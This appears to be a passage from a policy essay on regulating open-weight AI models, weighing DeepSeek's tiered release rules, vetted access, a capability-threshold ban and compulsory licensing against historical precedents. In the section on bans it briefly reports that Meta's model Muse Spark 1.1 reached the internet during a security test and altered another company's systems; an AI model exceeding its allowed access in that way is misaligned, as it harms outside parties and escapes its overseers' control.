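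DeepSeek adopted something similar for itself in December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, applied separately to hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can publish a model weaker than the best existing open-weight model once it passes the usual safety tests. A model that equals or beats the best open one needs further analysis and approval. If it also matches the best closed models, DeepSeek will publish the weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve releases in the upper two tiers.

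A model's tier therefore falls as competitors advance, so a model that DeepSeek holds back today may become easier to release in six months. But comparing a model with those of other companies gives only a rough guide to its danger. If a careless competitor published a hazardous model and DeepSeek's next model was slightly weaker, DeepSeek's would fall into the easiest tier. It is also unknown whether DeepSeek will follow its own policy when that means losing customers.

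An American rule delaying open-weight releases would currently achieve little by itself. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the best American one is already months behind the leading closed models, so delaying its release further would hardly change when attackers get a given ability.

### Access for vetted users

Anthropic and OpenAI have given selected organisations early access to their best hacking models through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In July, CNBC reported that the government had begun to decide which organisations could join (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026), though a White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases.

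Gross's study of wartime secrecy offers some support for such programmes, because the measured loss fell on inventors without government research contracts. A selected group may therefore keep much of the benefit of a restricted technology, while people outside it bear most of the loss. Gross could not tell how well the selection kept secrets from enemy governments.

A vetting programme is most likely to leave out small firms, as Bell did when it preferred licensees with patents to trade. An AI developer choosing partners will naturally start with its large customers. The people who find the most surprising uses may not be among the candidates anyone considers. In 1970, for example, few officials would have picked a Japanese camera company to reinvent the copier.

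The executive order partly addresses this by telling officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. But a bank with two computer technicians may not have time to use such a model. It might gain more from the order's clearinghouse, where government and industry jointly look for software flaws and distribute fixes, because the bank then only has to install an update.

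The Center for American Progress is more worried about favouritism. Without public rules, it argues, an administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model and refuse the Democrats. The case is hypothetical, and published criteria with a right of appeal would address much of the concern. Vetting also lets a developer cut off a user who abuses the model. Of these six options, only vetted access keeps leverage over recipients similar to the inspections and threat of losing fuel that may have restrained countries with civilian reactors.

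### A ban above a capability threshold

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that open models should go through the same safety reviews as closed ones, and that these reviews do little unless the government can ban models that fail. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, and MacCarthy sees no reason why open weights should exempt that model from testing.

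MacCarthy argues that a ban could work because most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face and run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. This answers the usual objection, which MacCarthy quotes from the reporter Tony Peng, that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. Even if people kept sharing a banned model illegally, the ban would make its misuse rarer, as bans on other illegal goods do.

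He is probably right about the largest models, which need expensive chips. But Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the abilities of the world's best models within a year. A ban that relies on data centres might therefore keep a given ability from ordinary criminals for about a year, and might hardly delay a foreign government with its own chips. That year could still be valuable if defenders used it.

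The secrecy orders suggest that a government can keep a technology out of public view for several years, at least in wartime and while it controls the inventors. The orders also seem to have done small companies lasting harm. But they are poor evidence about a ban in only one country. Effective control of open weights would require at least the United States and China to take part, and MacCarthy hopes the two could cooperate on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as they already do against online scam centres.

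Lawmakers would also have to choose a threshold. The EU's limit on training calculations is easy to check, but distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one that falls below the limit. Tests of dangerous abilities measure the risk more directly, though they can miss things. DeepSeek tests its open models without the safeguards of its online service, which is sensible because an attacker would run them that way.

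In July 2026 Anthropic and Nvidia both opposed blanket bans on open-weight models (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). Anthropic's opposition is somewhat persuasive because it sells access to closed models and might gain from a ban on free competitors, but rejecting a blanket ban leaves room for a narrow one. An earlier article in Just Security recommends deciding model by model. It objects that export controls would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access even for harmless users. American courts might also intervene. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is unsure whether weights are a form of speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections in case they are.

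### Compelling closed developers to license

Daniel Hanley, a policy analyst at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wrote in the Washington Monthly that compulsory licensing "worked when we imposed it on AT&T in the 1950s" and can work again. His case is reasonable, since the Bell studies found that other inventors built more on the freed patents, small companies gained most, and Bell kept up its research. Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also praised the 1956 decree in a 2025 speech. According to Mintz (2025), she credited it with seeding Silicon Valley and argued that America competes best through open markets, not by protecting its monopolies as China does. The claim about Silicon Valley is doubtful, because Bell had been licensing the transistor since 1952.

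For AI, an order that covered only patents would achieve very little, so a court would have to include weights or unpublished methods. If it ordered Anthropic to license Claude's weights to anyone for a set fee, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could offer Claude to millions of people almost at once, because they have the chips. A start-up would have to rent computing power, quite possibly from one of those three, and still couldn't train the next Claude. The likely result is cheaper access to Claude and very few new frontier developers.

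Licensees also need customers. Free patents did little for makers of telephone equipment while Bell's local companies bought from Bell's own factory. Programmers can switch between AI models fairly easily, but many people use whichever assistant comes with their phone or office software, and a licence to Claude's weights wouldn't help a newcomer reach those users. Hanley's best reply is that a court could add other obligations, such as selling computing power to everyone on equal terms. The Bell breakup supports this, since patenting rose once equipment makers could sell to Bell's former local companies.

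A compulsory licence open to everyone would also help foreign developers, much as Xerox's licences mainly helped its Japanese rivals. A court could restrict the licence to American companies, but if twenty of them held the weights, a leak from any one could make them available to everyone.

The slowness of antitrust cases may be the biggest practical obstacle. The Bell lawsuit took seven years to settle, and the case against Xerox took more than two. Patents were still valuable after that long, but open-weight models would have overtaken any model that existed when the lawsuit began. An AI company might offer those old weights in a settlement, as Bell offered its patents in the hope of keeping Western Electric. An order would have to cover future models to be of much use. Hanley could then no longer cite Bell's continued research as evidence that the order was safe, because Bell could still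 charge royalties on its new patents.
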